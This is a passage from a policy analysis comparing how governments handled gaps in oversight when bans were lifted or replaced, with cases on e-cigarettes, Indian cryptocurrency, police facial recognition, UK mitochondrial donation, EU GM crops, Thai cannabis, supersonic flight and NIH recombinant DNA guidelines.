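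The strict count still ends in August 2016, because several binding controls began then. Sellers could no longer sell to anyone under 18 or hand out free samples, and manufacturers had to register. But the most important control was review before sale, and most products were still waiting for it.

### What happened to teenage vaping

The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks US students each year, usually in spring, whether they have used tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, in the past 30 days. The table gives the results for high-school students.

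| Survey | High-school students using e-cigarettes | Event that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | The FDA accepts the *Sottera* ruling |
| 2012 | 2.8% | |
| 2013 | 4.5% | |
| 2014 | 13.4% | The FDA proposes the deeming rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | The JUUL e-cigarette enters the US market |
| 2016 | 11.3% | The rule takes effect in August, after the survey |
| 2017 | 11.7% | JUUL becomes the best-selling brand |
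| 2018 | 20.8% | |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Congress raises the purchase age to 21 in December |
| 2020 | 19.6% | The FDA acts against flavoured cartridges |
| 2021 | 11.3% | The survey moves online during the pandemic |
| 2022 | 14.1% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |
| 2025 | 7.1% | |

The early growth happened with no federal control in force. E-cigarette use nearly doubled in a year (Arrazola, Dube and King, 2013, *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*). By 2014, students used e-cigarettes more than any other tobacco product (Arrazola, Singh and colleagues, 2015, *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students*).

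The gap cannot account for the whole rise. Use fell by almost a third between the 2015 and 2016 surveys, before the rule took effect. Jamal, Gentzke and colleagues (2017), in *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students*, thought that state and local measures and education campaigns had probably helped reduce it. They also warned that changes in the survey's questions about e-cigarettes may have affected the figures. The steepest rise came later, when the FDA already had full authority. Use in the survey rose by 26 percentage points between 2011 and 2019, and about 16 of those came after the spring of 2016.

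*Vital Signs* (Gentzke, Creamer and colleagues, 2019) linked the 2018 jump to JUUL, a device shaped like a USB stick that students could use discreetly in class. A JUUL pod held as much nicotine as a pack of cigarettes, and JUUL sales rose by about 600 percent between 2016 and 2017. A new product design can explain the timing of the jump better than the legal position can.

Still, the gap probably contributed to it. JUUL went on sale in 2015, so it was among the products that the FDA allowed to stay on the market while their makers applied for permission. If it had gone on sale after August 2016, it would have needed that permission first. A survey of American students can't show how much difference this made, because it has no comparison group in which the FDA won its case.

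Later figures show that a binding control does little if the agency enforces it selectively. In February 2020 the FDA began to prioritise action against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. The share of high-school vapers who mainly used disposable devices rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020 (Wang, Neff and colleagues, *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students*, 2020). The survey began before the policy took effect, so the policy probably did not cause all of the switch, but disposables went on to dominate. Truth Initiative (2026), an anti-tobacco group, counted more than 7,000 e-cigarette items for sale by the end of 2024, 93 percent of them flavoured disposables, while the FDA had authorised only four disposables. Geek Bar, the most popular brand among young vapers in 2025, is not authorised either (Tobacco Reporter, *Geek Bar Leads with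 Youth Vapers*, 2026).

Total use has nonetheless fallen far below its peak. Birdsey, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) found that it fell about four points in a single year (*Tobacco Product Use Among U.S. Middle and High School Students*), and the survey's 2024 report found a further fall (*Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*). The FDA's latest edition, published in June 2026, puts high-school use at 7.1 percent (*Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)*). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes that overall youth use did not fall significantly between 2024 and 2025.

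Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Notes from the Field*, warned against comparing the 2021 figure with earlier years because some students answered at home, where they may have underreported their use, so the figure should be left out of any trend line. A different national study also complicates the decline, because it found that regular vaping among girls aged 15 to 17 rose from nearly 5 percent in 2021 to just under 8 percent in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Vaping More Popular Among Teen Girls Than Boys, Study Finds* (2026).

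### The case for having e-cigarettes on sale

If the FDA had won in 2010, adult smokers might have lost a less harmful source of nicotine. E-cigarettes burn nothing, and researchers quoted by HealthDay say vaping exposes users to fewer toxins and carcinogens than smoking. Gentzke and colleagues regard any use by young people as unsafe but accept that e-cigarettes could benefit adults who switch completely. The FDA now also describes authorised e-cigarettes as potentially beneficial, lower-risk options for adults who smoke, and has recently authorised four flavoured products that work only after the device has verified the user's age (FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*).

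Smoking among high-school students also fell from 15.8 percent to 8.0 percent between 2011 and 2016, while vaping spread. Teenage smoking had been falling for two decades, so this drop is weak evidence by itself that students were replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes, though supporters of e-cigarettes can read it that way. Gentzke and colleagues also cite some evidence that young people who vape are more likely to try cigarettes later. In 2018, the most common combination among high-school students who used several products was e-cigarettes and cigarettes.

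The substitution argument is a good reason to doubt that keeping e-cigarettes off the market would have been best, but it doesn't do much to justify the gap in oversight. An age limit, a list of ingredients and registration would have burdened adult smokers very little, yet none was required until 2016.

### India's central bank and cryptocurrency

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, lost a comparable case on different grounds. On April 5, 2018, it announced that the institutions it regulated must not serve anyone dealing in virtual currencies and must end existing relationships with them, according to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Internet And Mobile Association Of India v. Reserve Bank Of India* (2020). A formal circular followed the next day. It covered banks, other lenders and payment companies, but did not expressly forbid people to trade with each other directly,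 according to Conventus Law (2020). Trading therefore remained lawful. *Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) still calls the circular an effective ban, which is reasonable because an exchange can hardly take in or pay out rupees without a bank account.

The court struck the circular down on March 4, 2020, because it was out of proportion to the RBI's concerns. AZB & Partners' *Supreme Court Decision on Regulation of Virtual Currencies* (2020) explains that the challengers succeeded only on this ground. The RBI had not shown that any institution it regulated had suffered from dealing with the exchanges.

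This kind of defeat should be easier to recover from than the FDA's. The FDA had used the wrong statute and had to start again under another. The RBI had failed to justify so severe a measure, so it could have collected evidence and tried a milder one, such as conditions on exchanges' accounts. It did not issue a milder rule. In May 2021 it told banks to stop citing the invalidated circular to customers, but reminded them that they could still carry out the usual identity and money-laundering checks.

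Other parts of the government issued binding rules. From April 2022 India taxed gains on virtual assets at 30 percent, and from that July buyers or exchanges had to withhold 1 percent of most payments. These legal duties carry penalties, but they don't regulate how trading is conducted. The government first regulated conduct on March 7, 2023, when it brought exchanges and custodians under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act. They had to register with the financial intelligence unit, verify customers and report suspicious transactions. In 2024 the unit fined Binance, a large foreign exchange, about 188 million rupees for failing to comply.

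The gap lasted 36 months by that measure, or about 25 if the tax counts. Neither control protects customers if an exchange loses their money. A general cryptocurrency bill was on parliament's agenda in late 2021, but the government never introduced it. India still had no licensing law for exchanges in mid-2025.

### California lets a ban expire

California's AB 1215, a 2019 law, banned police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their footage. Anyone could sue for an order to stop a violation. The ban began on January 1, 2020, and ended on January 1, 2023, the expiry date the statute set. It never applied to fixed cameras or to comparing a picture from a shop's security system with police mugshots.

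The legislature had three years to decide what should follow the ban. In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford's SB 1038 would have made the ban permanent, but the bill failed and the ban lapsed on schedule. Two bills followed in 2023. Assemblymember Lori Wilson's AB 1034 would have restored the ban for a limited period, while AB 642, by Phil Ting, who had written the original ban, would have permitted facial recognition under minimum standards. Neither became law. Ting's 2024 bill, AB 1814, was much narrower and would have prohibited police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest or search, but it also failed.

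Police organisations had opposed the ban, and some civil-liberties groups opposed Ting's later bills because they feared weak standards would legitimise the technology. A legislator who wanted some binding control could therefore lose votes on both sides, and each failed bill left police free to use the technology.

At the end of the 2024 session, no statewide law specific to facial recognition on body cameras had replaced AB 1215. Police still had to obey constitutional limits on searches and arrests, and cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley had their own bans on official use. In a city without a ban, officers had only department policy to follow apart from the constitutional limits. Bills from 2025 and 2026 may have changed this and need to be checked. If none did, California had gone 47 months without such a law by December 2026.

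Exposure may have been smaller in practice than that number suggests, at least at first. Axon, the leading US maker of police body cameras, had said in 2019 that it would not put face matching on them for the time being. But Axon could withdraw that promise without the state's approval.

### Virginia makes the legislature act first

Virginia started with a stricter rule, which barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition from July 1, 2021, unless a statute expressly authorised it. This near-ban had no expiry date and would continue unless the legislature acted, so police departments that wanted the technology had to support a bill with rules in it.

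The legislature passed one the next year. SB 741 took effect on July 1, 2022, and replaced the near-ban with conditions, which it also applied to the state police:

- Police could use only software that a federal testing programme had evaluated, with at least 98 percent true positives on a relevant dataset and minimal differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
- They could search only for listed purposes, such as identifying someone they reasonably suspected of a crime, a missing person, a trafficking victim or a dead body.
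- They could not use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence.
- They could not track an identified person through public places in real time or build a database of faces from live video.
- Agencies had to publish a policy, keep records of searches and report each year on how they had used the technology.

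An operator who broke the agency's policy or searched for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour and had to retrain before using the system again. A second violation was a more serious misdemeanour, and the operator lost their job.

Virginia was not fully ready on the first day either, because the state police had until January 1, 2023, to publish a model policy. But a local department could not use the technology until both that policy and its own were public, so the unfinished policies delayed searches instead of leaving them uncontrolled. Some civil-liberties groups still found the conditions too loose, objecting to the long list of permitted purposes and to warrantless searches.

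## Writing the new rules before lifting the ban

Virginia's police could not use facial recognition until the legislature had set conditions for it. The UK also set rules before allowing a new fertility treatment, with far more preparation than Virginia, and no clinic could ever lawfully offer it without a licence. Thailand took cannabis off its list of narcotics in June 2022, before parliament had passed a law to govern it, and that law was still a bill in autumn 2026.

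Writing the rules first, as the UK did, is clearly better for oversight, but it has drawbacks. Some of the women who campaigned for the treatment were too old to benefit by the time a clinic could offer it. The European Union's experience with genetically modified crops suggests that replacement rules can also be so demanding that little changes for some applicants when a ban ends.

### Mitochondrial donation in the UK

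Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable and sometimes fatal disease. Mitochondrial donation moves the mother's nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all her genes, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. Embryologists can do this before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or just after (pronuclear transfer), as the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) explains.

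Under a British act of 1990, which Parliament amended in 2008, a clinic may place only "permitted" eggs and embryos in a woman, and the definition excluded any with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. Breaking this rule carries up to ten years in prison. The 2008 amendment also let ministers make exceptions for treatments to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. No such treatment was available yet, and the UK Government wrote in its official notes that the power was for use if the technology arrived and "was proven safe".

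Researchers at Newcastle University asked ministers to use the power in 2010. At the government's request, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, convened an expert panel. The panel reported three times and found no evidence that either technique was unsafe, but in June 2014 it still wanted more experiments before anyone was treated. The Department of Health consulted on draft regulations that year and received 1,857 responses, only 316 of which dealt with its questions. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment that would have blocked them, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015).

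| Date | Step | Could a clinic treat a patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Parliament gives ministers the power to make exceptions | No |
| 2011 to 2014 | The expert panel reports three times | No |
| February 2015 | Both Houses approve the regulations | No: they are not yet in force |
| October 29, 2015 | The regulations take effect | No: no clinic's licence covers the treatment |
| December 15, 2016 | The HFEA starts accepting applications from clinics | No |
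| 2017 | The Newcastle clinic receives a licence | Only once the HFEA approves a named patient |
| 2018 | The HFEA approves the first patients | Yes, but only those patients |

The UK Government's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) kept the prohibition but widened the definition of a permitted egg or embryo, with conditions built into the definition. The HFEA must first issue a decision that a named woman's eggs or embryos are at particular risk of having faulty mitochondrial DNA, and that there is a significant risk that a person with those faults would develop serious disease. If a doctor goes ahead without that decision, the embryo is not permitted and the original offence still applies.

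Many clinics already held licences to treat patients with permitted embryos, so the wider definition might have let all of them offer the new treatment immediately. Regulation 9 prevented this by excluding the new eggs and embryos from every licence that did not expressly mention them. It is two sentences long, and a less careful drafter could easily have left it out.

On the first day, therefore, the treatment was lawful in principle, but nobody could lawfully provide it because the HFEA was not ready to license anyone. Its staff had to prepare application forms, consent forms and decision trees for the committee that would judge each case. *Regulating mitochondrial donation*, a paper for the HFEA's board, includes drafts of all of these. The HFEA also reconvened the expert panel for another assessment before it would consider a licence, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy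 children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. The Newcastle team applied on the day applications opened, according to Newcastle University (2016).

If the HFEA had taken five years to write the rules instead of one, the treatment would have stayed illegal for those five years. When the FDA was slow to write its rule on e-cigarettes, by contrast, sellers could sell them without permission in the meantime. The UK had no regulatory gap, and would have had none however badly the regulator had performed.

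The UK had several advantages that other governments may lack. The HFEA had been licensing clinics for more than two decades. The Department of Health expected only 10 to 20 families a year to use the treatment at first, and only one clinic had the skills to provide it. No industry was already selling the treatment. An agency can assess each patient individually when there are so few, but this would be impractical for customers of cannabis shops.

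### What the wait cost, and what it bought

Doug Turnbull, one of the Newcastle researchers, told the patient charity The Lily Foundation (*Prof Sir Doug Turnbull on mitochondrial donation*) that some of the women who had helped to change the law hoped to be among the first to try the technique. By the time it became legal, many of them were older, and declining fertility made the treatment less viable. Wellcome, which funded much of the research, welcomed the licensing decision but said that for some families it "may have come too late".

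The regulations had been in force for nearly 14 months before the HFEA accepted any applications, a wait that held up roughly five or six women. This estimate assumes the later rate of approval, which was a little under five patients a year, with 35 approved between the first approvals in 2018 and July 1, 2025 (HFEA, 2025). The Department of Health's forecast of 10 to 20 families a year would put the number between about 11 and 23, but that forecast now looks too high. Healthed's *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough* criticises officials for overestimating how many people the treatment could help and so risking false hope.

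Some of those women could still have treatment later. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports eight live births among 22 women who had started or completed pronuclear transfer. (The HFEA gives the number treated as 25.) On those figures, the 14 months may have meant one or two fewer births. That is a small number for a health system but not for the families. The estimate leaves out the seven years between the 2008 power and the regulations, but much of that time went on research rather than drafting, and the panel was still asking for experiments near the end of it.

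The eight children were healthy at birth, with little or no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood. One later developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. All were developing normally when McFarland and colleagues reported on them. These results are encouraging, but eight children are too few to show how often a rare complication occurs. UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*, which summarises a STAT News article from November 2026, describes scientists and ethicists rethinking the risks and benefits. If those doubts grow, the HFEA can be more cautious when it decides on the next patient, without a new statute.

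Rules this specific can also go out of date. The regulations describe the two techniques step by step and rule out inserting DNA from a polar body, a small cell that an egg sheds as it matures. Some researchers had hoped to use polar bodies for the same purpose. If that method turned out to be safer, ministers would have to make new regulations before any clinic could use it.

### The European Union's halt on GM crops

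From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. No law forbade them, and companies could still apply under a 1990 directive, but national governments voted on the applications and too many withheld their support. For applicants, this was little different from a ban. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain, which set a fairly clear condition for approvals to resume.

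The EU met the condition with two regulations in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 set up a central procedure in which the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks of a GM food or feed before the Commission and national governments decide whether to approve it. It also requires a label on food made from GM crops even if no altered DNA survives in the product, as with refined oil. Accidental traces of an approved GM crop need no label if they make up no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Regulation 1830/2003 requires each business in the supply chain to tell the next one in writing that a product contains or comes from a GM organism, and to keep the records for five years.

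Both regulations applied from April 18, 2004. The Commission ended the halt a month later, on May 19, when it approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food. There was therefore no gap between the halt and the new rules.

The halt still caused the EU legal trouble. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in 2006. The panel found that the EU had maintained a moratorium at least from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU denied, and that it had caused "undue delay" in approval procedures. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The EU also argued that developing science and the shortcomings of its existing legislation justified the delays, but the panel accepted neither as a reason to hold up approvals in general.

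Under that part of the ruling, a government that already has an approval procedure and is bound by trade rules may not be free to leave applications undecided while it designs a better procedure. A statutory ban, such as the UK's on altered embryos, avoids this problem because there are no pending applications to delay, though it may face other challenges under trade law.

Critics of the 2003 regime argued that the EU had replaced the halt with rules burdensome enough to have the same effect. For farming, the record mostly supports them. The only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially is a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. The Commission approved a starch potato for planting in 2010, but its maker gave up on the European market within two years, and a court later annulled the approval. Since 2015, national governments have been able to forbid the growing of an approved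 GM crop without disputing its safety, and more than half quickly did so.

The objection is much weaker for imports. The Commission has approved dozens of GM crops as food or feed, and European livestock eat large quantities of GM soya. Labelling probably explains part of the contrast, because supermarkets have avoided foods that need a GM label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed don't need one. The duty to trace GM feed did not by itself stop the trade in it.

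The rules are also not the only reason for the lack of GM farming. National governments have hardly ever assembled the majority needed to approve or reject an application, which leaves the Commission to decide, and many of them would probably have opposed GM farming under lighter rules too. A better test of whether a replacement regime amounts to a ban is whether applicants who meet the written conditions get permits. A lawyer drafting a moratorium also has to watch for the separate problem of conditions that nobody can meet.

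### A second set of rules for newer techniques

The 2003 regime predates gene editing. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM legislation covers plants made with new mutagenesis techniques, which change a plant's own DNA. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in July 2023, and the Parliament and the national governments adopted them on June 17, 2026. The new rules cover these targeted changes and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from the same species or one the plant can breed with.

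The regulation divides plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of genetic changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials verify a plant's status, the law treats it like a conventional plant, although seed bags must carry a label and a public database must list the variety. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which remain subject to the GM regime's risk assessment, authorisation and labelling rules. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants cannot qualify for category 1, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

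The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028, and the existing GM rules cover these plants until then. The European Commission needs the two years to write the details, including what information a breeder must submit to prove category 1 status. It asked for evidence by September 28, 2026, and has scheduled an implementation conference for December 3. Its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) sets out the remaining steps.

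If those detailed rules come late, breeders will probably lose out, because a plant without verified status is not exempt from GM law. As under the UK's arrangement, a delay by the regulator prolongs the stricter rule. The drawback is a ten-year wait between the court ruling and the start of the new regime for plants that the EU now considers equivalent to conventional ones.

### Thailand legalises first

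Thailand's Bhumjaithai Party campaigned in the 2019 election on cannabis as a cash crop. Its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, became deputy prime minister and health minister, and in February 2022 he signed a notice removing the plant from the list of narcotics after 120 days. Parliament was supposed to pass a law to regulate cannabis in place of the narcotics listing. The House of Representatives gave the bill its first reading on June 8, 2022, one day before the delisting took effect.

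The notice set a fixed date for the delisting, whether or not the cannabis law was in force by then. A minister who wanted the law first could have tied the delisting to the day it took effect, so that a delay in parliament would also have delayed the market. The House sent the bill back for revision in September, and it lapsed when parliament was dissolved the following March.

Shops opened at once. After reports of people, including teenagers, going to hospital in the first days, the health ministry used existing laws to restrict cannabis. One notice treated cannabis smoke as a public nuisance. Another declared cannabis a controlled herb under a law on traditional medicine and prohibited sales to people under 20 and to pregnant or breastfeeding women. In November 2022 a further notice required sellers of cannabis flower to hold a licence.

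By the strict count, the gap lasted only about a week because the June notices covered everyone and carried penalties, but that count understates how exposed the public was. For five months, anybody could open a cannabis shop without a licence, and customers had no assurance of how strong the flower was or what else was in it. After that, shops needed a licence but could still sell to almost any adult, and by 2025 there were about 18,000 shops.

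Extracts containing more than 0.2 percent THC, however, stayed on the narcotics list, according to The Nation's *New cannabis-hemp extract rules take effect, limiting use to four purposes* (2026). Making or selling them required permission under a 2021 regulation, which allowed only medical use. That regulation stayed in force until April 26, 2026, when the government replaced it with one that also allows some other uses, including industrial ones. So in June 2022 Thailand still had a working licensing system for strong extracts but had none for flower, which can contain far more than 0.2 percent THC.

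In June 2025, days after Bhumjaithai left the governing coalition, the health minister, Somsak Thepsutin of the Pheu Thai party, restricted sales of cannabis flower to people with a prescription. He used a ministerial notice, as Anutin had done to loosen the rules. A shop may now sell a patient no more than 30 days' supply, and the flower must come from a certified farm. Selling without a licence or a prescription is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of 20,000 baht, or both. The Nation's *Cannabis buds remain prescription-only, ONCB warns retailers* reports that Thailand's narcotics control board was still reminding shops of these rules in July 2026. It also lists bans on advertising, online sales and vending machines.

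The government has since restricted cannabis sales licences to hospitals, clinics, pharmacies and registered herbal shops under a 2026 regulation, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand new cannabis rules lock down access to hospitals* (2026). In *Thailand's Cannabis Reset*, Homhuan (2026) advises shop owners to convert into clinics or pharmacies with qualified staff on site, and warns that the state would not automatically compensate them if it closed the old kind of shop outright. Many of these owners invested because the government had told them cannabis was a business opportunity.

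Thailand may now get the statute it lacked in 2022. The cabinet approved a medical-only cannabis bill on September 22, 2026 (Tomas, 2026, *Thailand Approves Strict Medical-Only Cannabis Law*). The bill would require licences across the supply chain (Berriex, 2026, *Thailand Advances Medical-Only Cannabis Bill as Adult-Use Era Fades*), but parliament still had to pass it. Meanwhile, the ministry keeps adding its own rules, and Tomas (2026, *Thailand Tightens Cannabis Rules as Medical Shift Begins*) described another nationwide set for dispensaries on November 10.

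The evidence on health is thin. Health ministry figures reported in the press in 2024 show that the number of people seeking treatment for cannabis-related psychological problems rose by about 70 percent, from about 37,000 in 2022 to about 63,000 in 2023. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but 2022 is a poor baseline because it already included more than six months of legal sales. People may also find it easier to tell a doctor about cannabis once they can't be arrested for it. The figures can't separate the effect of legalisation itself from the effect of legalising without shop licences, which is the comparison most relevant to whether rules should be written before a ban is lifted.

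### Supersonic flight and the missed deadline

The June 2025 order told the FAA to repeal the US supersonic ban and set an interim noise standard, both within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk. Repealing the ban without setting the standard might have left a gap in oversight. No gap has opened so far, mainly because the FAA missed both deadlines. Its proposal combines the repeal and the standard, so the ban stays in force until the agency finishes the rule.

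The FAA's proposed limit is strict, at roughly an eighteenth of the pressure of Concorde's boom. AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*, a notice from an association of airport executives, explains that operators would also have to follow any other conditions the agency set. Operators could propose their own methods of showing compliance, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The agency therefore doesn't have to prescribe a method now, but the first few approvals would determine much of what the standard means in practice.

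Takeoff and landing noise rules are further behind. The order gave the FAA 18 months, until December 6, 2026, to propose a standard, and the agency said in June that it planned to do so later in the year. The FAA (2020) had earlier proposed takeoff and landing noise rules that would have left the overland ban in place. Whether the ban is lifted before or after such rules are written, people near airports won't be exposed to an unregulated airliner, because the FAA can't certify a new type without noise rules for it.

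Free Times describes the House bill as allowing flights that produce no boom at ground level, while the FAA's proposal would accept a faint one. If the bill passed in that form, the FAA might have to revise its limit before or soon after finishing the rule.

### Rules first or repeal first

Whether to write the rules first depends largely on who suffers when the regulator is late. Patients in the UK and plant breeders in the EU bear the delay, so they have a reason to press the regulator to finish. Virginia's police were in the same position as the British patients, and their need for a statute helped to produce one. Repealing the ban first removes this pressure. In Thailand, the delay put customers at risk, including teenagers, while the shops had every reason to hope that the law would never come.

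Mistakes also tend to be easier to correct when the rules come first. The HFEA could end its delay by accepting applications. Thailand had to withdraw permission from thousands of businesses, and a minister tried to do so only after three years and a change of coalition. Congress is having similar difficulty with hemp.

Still, these cases don't prove that the order of events caused the results. The UK was dealing with only a few dozen patients and a single clinic, and it might have managed a somewhat careless repeal without much harm. The harm from waiting is also harder to see than the harm from a gap in the rules. Hospitals count people who are ill from cannabis, but nobody records the women who became too old for a treatment or the crops that breeders decided not to develop. A comparison based on recorded harm will therefore tend to favour writing the rules first.

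The case for repealing first is strongest when the ban does serious damage every day. Thailand released about 3,000 prisoners when it delisted cannabis, and it would be hard to justify keeping them in prison until the rules for shop licences were finished. But the government could have released them and stopped punishing possession in June 2022 while keeping commercial sale illegal until the licensing law was in force.

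A legislature can often split a ban in this way. It can stop punishing individuals immediately, because that requires no new regulator, and keep the market closed until a regulator is in place. Where the activity can't be divided, as with supersonic flight, the next best choice is probably the FAA's approach of putting the repeal and the first binding control in the same document. This works only if the agency already has the authority to issue both and resists pressure to publish the repeal before the standard is finished.

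## Replacing a ban with guidelines and funding conditions

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, cannot regulate laboratories the way the FAA regulates aircraft, but it can attach conditions to its grants. Twice in fifty years, scientists or officials halted a risky kind of research, and NIH's conditions were the main replacement.

Funding conditions don't bind a company that never applied for a grant, so anyone evaluating them as a replacement for a ban needs to know who does the work and who pays for it.

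### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

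NIH created the committee that October. (*Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) dates it to 1973, probably by mistake, since the letter asking for it came out in 1974.) In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. This agreement ended the pause well before anyone had measured the risk.

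NIH used the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and issued its own Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory following standard good practice.
- P2 added restrictions on entry and on procedures that release droplets into the air.
- P3 required controlled airflow and safety cabinets.
- P4 required a sealed, isolated facility, and the country had very few of these.

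The Guidelines combined these levels with biological containment, which meant using weakened strains of bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained prohibited.

Each institution also needed a committee to check its facilities and procedures. From 1978, at least a fifth of the members had to come from outside the institution. These committees still exist, and institutions must register them with NIH and report serious problems, violations and accidents within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures, according to NIH (2026).

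The penalty for breaking the conditions was the loss of NIH money. From 1978, the conditions covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such research, including projects that NIH did not fund. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants for trying gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

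### Companies and the failed bills

Hardly any of this applied to a company that took no NIH money. The omission mattered little in 1974, when universities did nearly all the research. But Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened two months before the Guidelines came out, and large drug companies were starting programmes too. Although nobody had weakened the rules, the Guidelines covered less of the research as it moved into industry.

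Most companies said they would follow the Guidelines anyway. They worried about revealing trade secrets and about a ten-litre limit on the volume of culture, which ruled out manufacturing. Eli Lilly still asked for NIH's agreement in 1979 before growing insulin-producing bacteria on a larger scale. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary scheme that let companies register projects while keeping commercial details confidential. Companies had good reasons to cooperate, since the FDA would have to approve their drugs and Congress might still legislate, but NIH could not inspect or stop a company that refused to cooperate.

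A federal interagency committee reviewed existing statutes, including worker-safety law and the new Toxic Substances Control Act, to see whether they covered all recombinant DNA research. In March 1977 it concluded that no law or combination of laws did, and recommended a new one. A similar review might have caught the hemp loophole in 2018.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that year. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission with power over public and private laboratories alike, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to give the power to the health department. Several things defeated them:

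- Many scientists who had supported the Guidelines lobbied against a statute, because they thought it would fix the rules just as the evidence was changing.
- New findings suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared in 1974.
- Universities wanted a federal law to override local rules, and other supporters of legislation wanted cities to be free to set stricter ones.

Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. A House bill passed committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote. The Guidelines probably also weakened the case for legislation, since members of Congress could see that most of the work already had oversight.

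### Cambridge passes its own law

In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and the city council asked for a halt to research at the two higher containment levels while a board of residents, none of them recombinant DNA researchers, studied the matter. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards.

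The council passed this into law in February 1977. Its ordinance applied to everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, including companies, and violators risked a daily fine and the closure of their laboratory. It also banned P4 work. The ordinance made NIH's grant conditions binding on everyone, so the city did not have to write its own containment standards.

A few other towns and the states of New York and Maryland passed similar rules. Cambridge's rules don't seem to have done the industry there much harm. The city updated its ordinance in 1981 to cover commercial work and later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Its success is evidence against the fear that companies would avoid any place with binding rules, though the ordinance may have done some harm that was outweighed by the city's advantages, notably Harvard and MIT.

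In most of the United States, no binding rule specific to recombinant DNA research ever applied to private laboratories. Biotechnology products were controlled under existing laws, and in 1986 the White House set out how the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture would apply those laws.

An earlier dispute over outdoor tests had shown that companies could ignore NIH without penalty, but not the EPA. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field test of modified bacteria because NIH had approved it without a proper environmental assessment. The order did not apply to companies, which did not need NIH's approval. Later that year the EPA began to require notice of such tests under pesticide law, and in 1986 it fined the company Advanced Genetic Sciences for an unauthorised test on trees on its roof in Oakland.

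### How the rules loosened

NIH relaxed the Guidelines as mostly reassuring evidence accumulated from hazard tests it had commissioned and from experience in hundreds of laboratories. A revision in late 1978 exempted roughly a third of experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. In 1980 NIH moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level. Two prominent biologists then proposed making the Guidelines voluntary for everyone, but NIH's advisory committee voted in 1982 to keep them compulsory for grant recipients.

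Congress could hardly have amended a statute as quickly as NIH revised its guidelines. Gunashekar and colleagues studied ten cases of technology oversight, including the NIH committee, and list adaptability among the lessons. But NIH could have changed the technical rules just as quickly if Congress had given it authority over private laboratories and let it write the containment standards. Flexibility is a good reason to keep containment levels out of a statute, but not a reason to exempt companies.

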